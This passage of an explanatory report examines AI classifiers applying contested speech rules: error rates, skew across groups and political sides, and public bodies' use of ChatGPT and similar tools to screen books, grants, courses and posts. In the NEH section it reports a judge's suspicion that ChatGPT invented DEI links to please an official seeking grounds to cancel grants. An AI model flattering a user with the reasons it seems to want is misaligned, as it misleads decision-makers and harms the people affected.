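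Von Cossel's best precision, 0.86, came from a test set in which about 9 per cent of posts were punishable, and precision falls when such posts are rarer. On a platform where the share was 1 per cent, GPT-4o would have a precision of about a third with the tree and under 6 per cent with the plain prompt, assuming the same recall and false positive rates. Even with the tree, most flagged posts would then be lawful, so a platform that deletes only posts more likely unlawful than not should leave a flagged post up until somebody has checked it. Zufall and colleagues advise against using any system for legal decisions without human supervision.

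### What to do with "undecided"

Some questions cannot be answered from the text. The last two steps of the insult scheme can also conflict, for example when a tweet attacks a minister's asylum policy and adds abuse that contributes nothing to the argument. A court would weigh the circumstances of the case. The 2019 scheme deliberately omits that weighing, but the competition accepted only "true" or "false".

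| Public interest? | Abusive criticism? | Result under the scheme | If doubt favours the speaker | If doubt leads to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Usually lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| No | Yes | Usually punishable | Punishable | Punishable |
| Yes | Yes | Open | Lawful | Punishable |
| No | No | Open | Lawful | Punishable |

Gnadt and colleagues resolved every undecided case as "not punishable", citing the principle that doubt benefits the accused. They acknowledge that the opposite choice would be defensible for a screening tool, the use they recommend. Their default leaves up abuse that a court might punish, while the opposite default sends lawful political criticism to a reviewer or, if no reviewer exists, deletes it.

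The default has an even larger effect at the third step. Whether a factual claim is defamatory can depend on whether it is true, and the text of a tweet can't establish that. The prompt therefore tells the model to classify a post that is mainly a factual claim as not criminally relevant. Defamation under § 186 and intentional defamation under § 187 both concern factual claims, so in practice the model mainly finds insults. If somebody tweets a made-up claim that a named teacher sells drugs to pupils, a model that follows the prompt will clear the tweet, although this is a typical case of intentional defamation.

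For 648 tweets, about a fifth of the total, Gemma 4 26B responded to the first question with a request for more information instead of an answer. This happened when it received the six questions separately and without examples. Many of these tweets used pronouns such as "they" without making clear who was meant. The researchers excluded these responses from the scores. When the prompt included examples that always ended in true or false, the model almost always output one or the other, although the tweets were no clearer.

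A developer could allow "unclear" as an answer. With AND, a single no would still make a post lawful, so a post that targets nobody would be lawful even if every other answer was unclear. A post would count as unclear only if no required element had failed and at least one was in doubt. The "German potatoes" post would be yes AND yes AND unclear, and a lawyer could decide it. The lawyer would see only cases in which the doubt affects the result. Von Cossel proposes, as future work, replacing the yes-or-no answers with graded scores, but somebody would then have to choose the score at which a doubtful element counts as met.

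In his present tree, that choice lies partly in the notes attached to each question. A note stating that a majority can't face the required threat of exclusion would lead the model to clear every post like the one about potatoes. A lawyer who disagreed could rewrite that one note and reverse the result for all those posts. The tree makes such a choice easy to find and change, but a platform that adopts it still has to decide whose reading of the public-peace element to put in the note.

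## Do the errors fall more heavily on some groups or political sides?

A platform that adopts von Cossel's reading of the public-peace element will remove calls for violence against migrants but leave up the same calls against ethnic Germans. This will produce a large gap in removals between the two groups. The gap alone doesn't show that the classifier is biased, because that depends on which of its decisions were wrong.

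### Unequal removals and unequal errors

A classifier is skewed if its error rates differ between groups or political sides on content with the same legal status. If its false positive rate is higher for one side, that side loses a larger share of its lawful posts. If its recall is lower for one side, a larger share of that side's unlawful posts stays up. Recall can also be lower for unlawful attacks on one group, which leaves that group less protected.

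Removal totals can't show whether errors fall more heavily on some groups or political sides. In the two invented cases below, each side writes 10,000 posts, and the classifier catches 80 per cent of the unlawful posts.

| | Unlawful posts | Unlawful posts removed | False positive rate | Lawful posts removed | All removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, side A | 200 | 160 | 2% | 196 | 356 |
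| Case 1, side B | 100 | 80 | 2% | 198 | 278 |
| Case 2, side A | 100 | 80 | 4% | 396 | 476 |
| Case 2, side B | 100 | 80 | 2% | 198 | 278 |

In case 1, side A had 28 per cent more posts removed than side B because it wrote twice as many unlawful ones. It lost two fewer lawful posts than side B. The classifier is skewed only in case 2, where both sides broke the law equally often but side A lost twice as many lawful posts.

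A classifier can have a higher false positive rate for one political side even if it would treat the same post identically whoever wrote it. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 per cent of harsh but lawful posts and 1 per cent of mild ones, regardless of side. If 30 per cent of side A's lawful posts are harsh and only 10 per cent of side B's are, the false positive rates are 3.7 per cent for side A and 1.9 per cent for side B. Side A bears more of the errors only because a larger share of its lawful posts are harsh. Testers can check whether a classifier also treats similar posts differently by comparing posts that are equally close to the legal line, or by changing only the group or party in a post and seeing whether the result changes.

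### Suspensions on Twitter

Conservatives in the United States have long accused social media companies of bias, partly because the companies suspend conservative accounts more often. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Donald Trump's supporters were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as Joe Biden's, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. Trump's supporters had also shared many more links to untrustworthy news sites, even when the sites were rated by panels of only Republicans.

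The same pattern appeared in data from 16 countries. Mosleh and colleagues argue that even a politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore lead to more sanctions against conservatives, as in case 1.

Their study shows that the gap in suspensions is poor evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that Twitter was neutral. Conservatives could have shared more misinformation and also suffered more wrongful suspensions. To find out, somebody would have to check the suspensions and calculate how often Twitter suspended users on each side who had broken no rule.

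Another objection is that "misinformation" is a vague term, and the people who define it may have political views. Reason, a libertarian magazine, focused on this word in its coverage of the study. The Republican-only panels partly answer the objection. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, address it further using Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users judge whether posts are misleading. A post counted as misleading only if a diverse range of users agreed, so no professional fact-checker was involved. Republicans wrote 2.3 times as many of these posts as Democrats, though they weren't noticeably overrepresented among X's users.

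Volunteers choose which posts to annotate, so the ratio doesn't come from a random sample. It also concerns factual claims, and people from both parties can sometimes agree on those after checking a source. No comparable check exists for whether a post stirs up hostility "beyond mere rejection or contempt".

### Five commercial moderation services

Many websites moderate comments by sending each one to a technology company's software, which returns a score. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. The table shows the services' error rates on two collections of English posts. HateXplain has short posts with mostly explicit language, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has many posts that only imply a stereotype.

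| Service | HateXplain: false positive rate | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | SBIC: false positive rate | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

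Every service had a higher false positive rate on the explicit posts and missed a larger share of the implicitly hateful ones. Some of these errors come from the threshold rather than the scores. OpenAI's scores separated hateful from harmless SBIC posts much better than its final labels did, so a different threshold would have helped. Most companies gave customers little guidance on choosing a threshold.

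The services relied heavily on words that name groups. Given 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jews, Google's service labelled 385 as toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. The sentences came from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection. The researchers sometimes doubted its labels, but few people would dispute as many as 185 of the "harmless" labels.

Hartmann and colleagues also replaced neutral words for minorities with the corresponding majority word, such as "gay" with "straight", and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. For most groups, scores were higher with the minority word, and the effect was strongest for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, which would be enough to get a sentence with a score of 0.5 removed if the threshold were 0.7. Words for Latinos mostly lowered the score slightly.

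A likely reason is that the training data contain these words mainly in attacks. Annotators had labelled 85 per cent of the HateXplain sentences used in the swap test as hate speech. A program trained on similar data can reduce its overall errors by treating the words themselves as a sign of hate speech, but it then wrongly flags some people who use them to describe themselves.

The researchers then read about 2,000 of the mistakes. Between 6 and 9 per cent of each service's false positives were counter-speech, meaning posts that argue against hatred and often quote it. Reclaimed slurs were up to 10 per cent of OpenAI's false positives and none of Google's or Perspective's. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech. If a service makes thousands of other mistakes, counter-speech will be a small share of its errors even if it flags every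 such post.

The readers also disagreed with some of the reference labels. They considered 2 to 13 per cent of the supposed false positives hateful and were unsure about another 9 to 17 per cent. No lawyer judged any of the posts.

### Slurs on Twitch

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the tool that the streaming site Twitch offers for moderating live chats. They had bots post more than 107,000 comments in private channels set up for the test. With its discrimination filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22 per cent of the hateful comments and 16 per cent of the harmless ones.

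Slurs explain much of this result. The researchers chose 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had let through and replaced the ordinary name of each group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Twitch's rules allow such words when a speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way or as a term of endearment. To test this exception, the researchers had a language model use each of 20 sensitive expressions in harmless sentences, such as ones that educate people or support the group in question. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest.

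The 89.5 per cent figure applies only to sentences written to contain such expressions, so it is weak evidence about ordinary chat. The errors matter most to people who use these words about themselves, who are often members of the group that the rule against slurs should protect. A court can ask who is speaking and to whom, but AutoMod apparently didn't even use the other messages in the chat, since it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments whether or not harmless ones appeared between them.

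Giving a classifier information about the speaker creates a different risk. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to posts, either by stating it or through features such as dialect, and found that four language models sometimes changed their verdicts, more often for some ethnicities than others. Some changes may be right, because a slur can mean something different when a member of the group it targets uses it. But the verdict should stay the same when the speaker's ethnicity doesn't affect what the post means, as with a complaint about the weather.

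### The same sentence about 125 groups

*Model-Dependent Moderation*, a 2025 study by Fasching and Lelkes at the University of Pennsylvania, compared how seven systems scored more than 1.3 million sentences. The sentences came from templates such as "All [group] are" followed by an insult, filled in with 125 groups, some defined by race or religion and others by politics, education or interests.

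| Hostile sentences about | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.94 (Mistral's moderation service) | 0.42 (OpenAI's moderation service) |
| Christians | 0.97 (Mistral's moderation service) | 0.59 (GPT-4o and Perspective) |

These gaps somewhat overstate how far the systems' decisions differ, because each system has its own threshold. OpenAI's moderation service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.40, while Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both. But a website that changes its supplier may still unintentionally change which groups it protects.

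A group's reputation also affected some systems' scores. When Fasching and Lelkes put "alt-right members" into friendly sentences, Mistral's moderation service gave an average score of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. Across all friendly sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02. Praise for a far-right movement may break a platform's rules on extremism, but it isn't hate speech against that movement.

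The study mainly measures how well the systems protect the people targeted in the test sentences. It doesn't show whether conservatives or progressives have more of their lawful posts removed, because the sentences have no author and real political arguments seldom resemble sentences built from templates.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known finding of unequal errors on a large platform comes from a review of how Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. BSR, the consultancy Meta hired to do the review, reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and had more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules. BSR found no intention to discriminate.

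One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched for violations only in Arabic. Another was that a contractor had mistakenly copied terms into a word list from a US government list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group. As a result, Meta blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, though Al-Aqsa is also the name of a mosque in Jerusalem.

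BSR's finding is much better evidence of skew than a difference in removal totals, because it concerns mistakes. But errors per user aren't a false positive rate, since users of one language may have written more posts about the conflict than users of the other.

Meta then built a Hebrew classifier. In October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wasn't yet using the classifier on Instagram comments because the company had too little data. The newspaper also reported that Meta had lowered the certainty its systems needed before hiding a comment as hostile, from the usual 80 per cent to 25 per cent for comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta was responding to a surge in hateful comments, and the lower threshold probably hid more of them. But it also raised the false positive rate for lawful comments from one population, even if the classifier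 scored everyone's comments equally well.

Meta used to remove posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", to refer to anyone on the company's list of dangerous people. In 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, said this word had led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. The Board recommended ending the blanket ban because the word has several meanings and people often use it in news reports or to mourn the dead. Meta agreed to remove such posts only when they also contained a sign of violence or broke another rule.

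### Sexual-content rules and queer speech

Rules about sexual content can affect groups differently without mentioning them. In January 2023 the Oversight Board decided a case about two Instagram posts by an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The photographs showed them bare-chested with their nipples covered, and the captions discussed transgender healthcare and raised money for one partner's chest surgery. Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation after user reports and alerts from its automated systems. After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the posts and admitted that removing them was a mistake.

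A classifier that looks for bare skin and a request for money can also flag a fundraiser for surgery, a risk that fundraisers without such images don't run. Meta's Oversight Board overturned the company's original removals and criticised the solicitation rule as too broad. It also objected that Meta's nudity rules depend on whether a body is male or female, which reviewers often can't judge from a photograph of a transgender or non-binary person.

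One case can't establish an error rate. But in the swap test by Hartmann and colleagues, all five services gave higher scores to sentences with words for sexual minorities, which makes it more likely that such mistakes are systematic, at least for text. Under German law, a reviewer would have to ask a different question, since § 130 doesn't cover nudity or fundraising.

### A discussion about Democrats or Republicans

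Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closest to running a swap test for political sides, in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They took 5,000 comments from news sites that human annotators had judged harmless, and before each comment they added a short introduction that placed it in a discussion about Democrats, Republicans or a neutral topic. The table shows how much the false positive rate rose compared with the neutral introduction.

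| Model | Discussion about Democrats | Discussion about Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 points | 0.16 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 points | 1.16 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 points | 1.06 points |

All three models flagged more harmless comments in discussions about Republicans. The difference was only 8 comments in 5,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 39 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44 for Llama. Such differences could still affect many people on a platform with millions of political comments a day.

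It isn't clear who would be disadvantaged by this. The introduction gives the topic, and a discussion about Republicans includes their critics as well as their supporters. A model that is more likely to classify comments in that discussion as abusive may remove more lawful comments from both. The labels also concern toxicity rather than illegality, and all three models are several generations old. Newer models may show a smaller difference, or one in the opposite direction.

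### Models with a political persona

A company can also introduce a political slant through its own prompt. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had open models answer a political questionnaire in the role of each of 200,000 personas, which were short descriptions of invented people. They then selected 400 personas whose answers were especially far from the political centre and had the models moderate posts in those roles.

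On a general collection of hate speech, the personas hardly affected accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B scored 80.8 per cent without a persona and 81.3 per cent on average with one. The differences were much larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The table shows the share of these posts that the models labelled hateful.

| Model | Attacks on left-wingers: left persona | Attacks on left-wingers: right persona | Attacks on right-wingers: left persona | Attacks on right-wingers: right persona |
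|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 42% | 57% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48% | 35% | 44% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 41% | 63% | 76% |

When given a left-wing persona, the smallest model was stricter whichever side a post attacked. The two larger models were stricter about attacks on their persona's own side. With a right-wing persona, Llama 3.1 70B detected 76 per cent of attacks on right-wingers but 41 per cent of attacks on left-wingers. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed this, since few posts in such a test attack a political group.

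Annotators had labelled all 688 posts hateful, so the test measures recall and can't show how many lawful posts each persona would remove. The researchers also chose extreme personas to make any effect easier to see, and few companies would give a moderation model such a persona. But a forum for one political movement might describe its members and their values in the prompt, which could have a similar but milder effect.

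Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect may grow as models become better at playing roles. The evidence is thin because only two of the three models, both from the Llama family, are directly comparable. The figures also don't show which way a model leans without a persona.

### More safety training, less influence

Safety training might make a model harder to slant in this way. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones, which have few such restrictions, on explicit and implicit hate speech. The safety-trained models were more accurate, at 69.0 per cent against 64.1 per cent, and political personas influenced them less. This counts against the idea that uncensored models classify speech more neutrally.

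Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution against crediting safety training alone, since the models differed in other ways too. They also found that performance varied widely depending on which group a post targeted, and that all the models had trouble with irony. A model that resists personas may still have a slant from its training, and its resistance would make that slant harder to correct with a prompt.

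Telling a model to be neutral may not remove political skew. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three open models as annotators of public debate. Zephyr failed to flag 73 per cent of offensive texts, while Mistral wrongly flagged 60 per cent of texts that weren't hate speech. Even when the prompt asked for neutrality, all three models put too many texts in the neutral category and underestimated the share opposing abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points.

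That last task involved no removal decisions, but it suggests that a model can misread one side's position without being hostile to it. This matters to any platform that uses a model to check whether its moderation is politically balanced.

### When the law itself treats groups differently

In most of these tests, a classifier counts as fair if it gives the same answer whichever group a sentence attacks, but a statute may require different answers. Fasching and Lelkes found an average score of 0.79 for hostile sentences about racial groups and 0.56 for those about ideological groups. The EU scheme used by Zufall and colleagues protects people on grounds such as race and religion but not political opinion. A classifier that applied this scheme should therefore show an even larger gap, and equal scores would mean that it was misapplying the law.

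Skew is harder to measure when the law is disputed. Suppose a classifier receives 100 calls for violence against migrants living in Germany and 100 against ethnic Germans, and flags only the first 100. On von Cossel's reading of the public-peace element, which decided the "potatoes" case, the classifier has made no mistakes and has no skew. A lawyer who thinks the provision protects majorities equally would say that the same output shows a recall of 100 per cent for calls against migrants and zero for calls against ethnic Germans.

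The same applies to political speech. A classifier that flags every use of "from the river to the sea" will remove many pro-Palestinian posts and few pro-Israeli ones. Most of these removals are correct under the Berlin courts' approach, and the gap resembles case 1. Under the Mannheim court's approach, many are false positives, almost all of them pro-Palestinian posts, as in case 2. Auditors who report a single figure for skew have therefore adopted one court's approach, perhaps without realising it.

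Critics can still object that the law is unfair to one side. Parliament or the Constitutional Court should address that objection, because a developer who evened out removals between the sides would be overriding the statute.

### How an audit by political side could work

None of the studies described here uses legal labels to measure political skew. The Twitter study compares suspensions with the sharing of poor-quality news. The swap tests and the persona experiment use labels for toxicity or hate, many of which would apply to lawful posts. The audit of the medium-sized German platform did use legal labels and found ordinary political comments among the deletions, but it didn't compare political sides. There is therefore very little direct evidence that classifiers enforce speech laws more harshly against the left or the right, or that they treat both sides alike.

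An audit could have lawyers blindly judge random samples of posts from each political side, much as in the German audit. It would need roughly 1,140 lawful posts from each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 4 and 2 per cent. A regulator or a well-funded university could afford this.

Differences in recall are much harder to measure. About 80 unlawful posts from each side would be enough to detect a difference between recall of 80 per cent and 60 per cent. But if only 1 per cent of posts are unlawful, the lawyers would have to read about 8,000 posts from each side to find that many. They couldn't read only the posts the classifier flagged, because measuring recall also requires finding the unlawful posts it missed.

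The lawyers should hold different political views, since annotators' politics can affect how they judge offensive posts. If all the lawyers shared the classifier's slant, the audit would find no skew. They should also record which reading of the law they applied to disputed posts, so that others can recalculate the error rates under the rival reading.

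## What happened when public bodies used AI to apply vague orders?

Public bodies also use AI to apply vague rules, and when they make mistakes, a school can lose library books or a researcher can lose a grant. Public records and press reports let us compare the rule with what officials asked the system to do in four cases. Three are American, and the fourth is KIVI, a tool German media regulators use to search for unlawful posts, including incitement to hatred.

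### Library books in Iowa

A 2023 Iowa law, Senate File 496, allows school libraries to stock only "age appropriate" books, and none with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". The law uses the definition of "sex act" in section 702.17 of the state code (The Gazette, 2023). Schools said the state had given them no guidance, and the education department did not plan to issue any, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I. to Help Determine Which Books*.

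In Mason City, staff began with lists of books often challenged in school districts. They dropped the titles challenged for reasons other than sexual content and checked which of the rest were in their own libraries. Just over 40 remained. For each one, they asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" (Fortune, 2023). If the answer was yes, the district removed the book. It removed 19 in all, according to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023).

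The question closely followed the wording of the law but left out the definition in section 702.17. It also gave ChatGPT only the book's title, so the answer depended on what the model had learned about the book in training. For a frequently challenged book, that probably included many complaints about its sexual content.

Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent responsible, said it was "simply not feasible to read every book". She told Fox News that ChatGPT did not have the final say and that she would read the doubtful titles herself, "five or six books instead of thousands". But her staff had already cut the thousands to about 40 without AI. Reading those 40 would have been a lot of work just before the start of a school year, but several teachers could have shared it. The method also missed any book with a sex scene if nobody had challenged the book elsewhere. In Mason City, no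 parent had challenged a book for at least 20 years, according to District Administration's *How this Iowa district deployed AI to ban 19 books*.

Exman said the law made individual teachers and librarians criminally liable for violations. Removing too many books carried no comparable risk, so the district had much the same reason to err towards removal as a platform that is fined only for removing too little.

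The district reversed one removal, Buzz Bissinger's *Friday Night Lights*, after The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) published his complaint that anyone who bans a book "might as well read it". Parents could ask the district to reconsider the other removals. An author with less access to a newspaper might have waited much longer for a reversal.

### Humanities grants and "DEI"

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) "to the maximum extent allowed by law", and to identify grantees that had received money to provide or advance such programmes. In another order that day, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". In a third, in February, he gave them 30 days to review all their grants.

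The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, funds research, museums and archives. Its staff rated the grants made since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable", by how closely they seemed to involve the subjects named in the orders. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then took over. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge McMahon (2026) writes that neither had any experience of managing grants or judging humanities projects.

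Fox first searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Some of these words describe work that Congress had told the NEH to support. In the law that created the agency, Congress asked it to reflect the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities.

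Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions of them into ChatGPT, 1,162 in all according to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the organisations that sued. For each, he asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in less than 120 characters. The prompt also ruled out the phrases "this initiative" and "this description" (Fortune, 2026). Fox didn't define DEI, and he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. In the wrong-statute test, older models often failed to follow a law even when they had its full text, whereas Fox gave ChatGPT only an abbreviation.

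His question was much wider than the order, because a grant can relate to DEI without providing or advancing it. The answer would also have been yes for a historian who wrote a book against DEI programmes. The table shows four of the projects that ChatGPT linked to DEI.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses | Insight into Jewish thought |
| A history of how plastics companies got cities to change their building codes | The industry's influence on municipal officials, followed by "#DEI" |
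| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | Inclusivity, by preserving "underrepresented voices" |
| Digitising old books with movable flaps | "Promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" |

These cases involve two kinds of mistake. The newspapers arguably relate to diversity, so ChatGPT may have answered Fox's question correctly, and the fault lay in the question. The same goes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, for which ChatGPT also answered yes. The plastics project is hard to connect with DEI on any reading, so the error there was in the model's answer. That answer also ran to more than 170 characters and used the phrase "this description".

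McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is plausible, though the words "relate at all" could explain many of the yes answers on their own. Fox could have checked by asking about the same grants twice, or asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI.

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald was later shown some of the reasons while under oath and agreed that they did not make sense.

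DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. With roughly 97 per cent of grants cancelled, ChatGPT's answers can't have separated many good grants from bad ones. Another NEH official testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to cancel grants that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration". For many grants, ChatGPT may have supplied a reason for a cancellation that DOGE would have made anyway.

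Recipients had little chance to point out the errors. One version of the termination letter referred to the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

The DOGE officials gave speed as their reason. Cavanaugh testified that they wanted to stop government employees "dragging their feet on cancellations". Fox had told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh admitted that none had come from the White House and called Fox's claim a pressure tactic. The staff's ratings were already available as a human alternative. If DOGE distrusted them, it could have had people read the applications, which neither man did. At an hour each, about seven people could have read all 1,162 applications in a month, roughly the time the February order allowed.

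McMahon had suspended the terminations in 2025, and on 7 May 2026 she permanently barred the government from enforcing them, the Free Speech Center reports. She ruled that they violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog. Even a model that identified DEI projects perfectly would not have made the terminations lawful, because it would still have been sorting grants by viewpoint for people with no power to cancel them.

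### Course descriptions in Texas

In autumn 2025, six public university systems in Texas began reviewing courses with material that could be read as advocating "race and gender ideology", according to the free-speech group FIRE. Emails obtained by The Texas Tribune (2025) show that staff at one of them, Texas A&M, used AI software to search syllabuses and course descriptions for words that might cause trouble under new policies on teaching about race and gender.

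Korry Castillo, a senior official, tested the tool by asking how many courses at one regional university discussed feminism, and got a different number each time she reworded the question (Priest, 2025, *Texas universities deploy AI tools to review and rewrite how some courses*). She told colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or they needed to fine-tune it. A simpler explanation is that "discuss feminism" has no fixed meaning. A course on the Victorian novel might spend one week on feminism, and a small change of wording could decide whether it counts. Her question was also broader than a limit on advocacy, since a course can discuss feminism without promoting it.

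Administrators at Texas State University suggested that lecturers revise their course descriptions with an AI writing assistant, and urged them to drop words such as "challenging" and "decolonizing". A course called "Combating Racism in Healthcare" might become "Race and Public Health in America". A lecturer could follow this advice and still teach the same course, so if the university later screened the new descriptions, it would find fewer problems whether or not the teaching had changed.

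Texas A&M officials said that the controversy behind their audit arose because a course's content didn't match its catalogue description, and that they wanted students to know what they were signing up for. They could have asked the lecturers, who know what they teach. Some of the orders would have been hard for anyone to apply. The University of North Texas System told its campuses to check every syllabus against "all current applicable state and federal laws, executive orders, and court orders" by 1 January. The Texas Tribune found that the system did not say whether it thought those rules forbid teaching that there are more than two sexes. There is no sign that the system used AI, but a model given the same instruction would have had even less guidance than Fox's prompt provided.

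FIRE reports that the Texas reviews led to cancelled and altered courses. It isn't known how many of those changes, if any, began with an AI search.

### KIVI, the German regulators' search tool

Germany's 14 regional media authorities enforce a treaty between the states on protecting minors from harmful media. It covers some fairly clear categories, such as symbols of banned organisations, and some open ones, such as incitement to hatred and depictions of violence that violate human dignity. Since 2022 all 14 have used the AI tool KIVI, which North Rhine-Westphalia's authority began developing in 2020.

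Matthias Henke of Lower Saxony's media authority explained KIVI to a parliamentary committee in April 2024 (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2024). The tool searches platforms and websites for more than 1,200 keywords that are violations in themselves or often appear alongside them. Classifiers trained on examples then analyse the text, images, video and sound in the results. Staff assess each suspected violation and decide whether to act.

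KIVI had flagged 45,000 suspected violations since about mid-2022, and staff had confirmed 10,000 of them, a precision of about 22 per cent measured against the staff's judgement. Precision was 50 per cent for Holocaust denial and about 25 per cent for pornography with real people. Pornography is easier to recognise than Holocaust denial, but its figure may be lower because much of it is lawful if minors can't access it. Henke gave no separate figure for incitement to hatred, the category whose boundaries are most disputed.

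He justified using KIVI on the grounds that it can examine more than 10,000 pages a day, whereas staff would otherwise have to search by hand. In Lower Saxony, the number of enforcement measures rose elevenfold from 2022 to 2023. Nobody has counted the violations that KIVI misses, but there must be many on Facebook and Instagram, because their owner, Meta, blocks the tool.

Confirming a violation does not establish that it is a crime. Berlin's government said that the regulator's staff apply media law and make no final assessment under criminal law, in its answer to a question from the AfD politician Eschricht (*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht*, 2026). Thuringia's government says that the Federal Criminal Police Office makes the first solid check for criminality. Thuringia's regulator sent only 16 KIVI finds directly to prosecutors in 2022 and 2023, according to the Thüringer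 Landtag's *„Künstliche Intelligenz vigilare“ (KIVI)* (2026). But a post can be removed without a conviction. Henke said that when regulators ask large platforms to remove something, the platforms do so within 7 to 14 days in 85 to 90 per cent of cases.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The regulators keep the keyword list secret so that people can't word their posts to avoid it. Berlin's regulator doesn't record by offence which finds its staff confirmed or which it passed to the police, so nobody can tell whether KIVI's precision for incitement has improved since 2022. A new state media treaty, submitted in draft to Berlin's state parliament, sets statutory requirements for the regulators' use of KIVI.

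### Where human review made a difference

| Case | How the instruction changed the rule | Who checked the results | What is known to have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa library books | Same words, without the legal definition | An official, for doubtful titles | The district restored one book after press coverage |
| NEH grants | From advancing DEI to relating "at all" to it | The acting chair, whom DOGE overruled | A court blocked the terminations |
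| Texas A&M courses | From limits on teaching to a search for words and topics | Unknown | Unknown |
| KIVI | Widened on purpose, to find candidates for review | Regulators' staff, for every find | Staff rejected about 78 per cent of finds |

An instruction that is broader than the rule does little harm if somebody then applies the rule. KIVI works this way, much like the two-stage screening that von Cossel suggests for platforms. Its reviewers know the law and open each post, and nothing happens to the post unless they confirm the find. At the NEH, a grant would be cancelled unless somebody intervened, and the one official who tried to intervene was unable to prevent cancellation.

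KIVI may still influence its reviewers. According to the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech*, they see a suspected category, such as hate speech, before they open the post. They reject many of the tool's finds, but the label might make a borderline post look worse. The regulators could measure this by hiding the label for a random sample of posts and comparing how often staff confirm a violation with and without it.

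Much less is known about consistency. Castillo's is the only recorded test of it in these cases, and she changed the wording each time, so it doesn't show how often the same question would have produced a different answer. The officials could easily have run their questions a second time. If 5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers about the 1,162 grants had changed, chance would have decided whether about 58 projects were labelled DEI.

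## What can be expected of an AI system told to interpret a contested rule?

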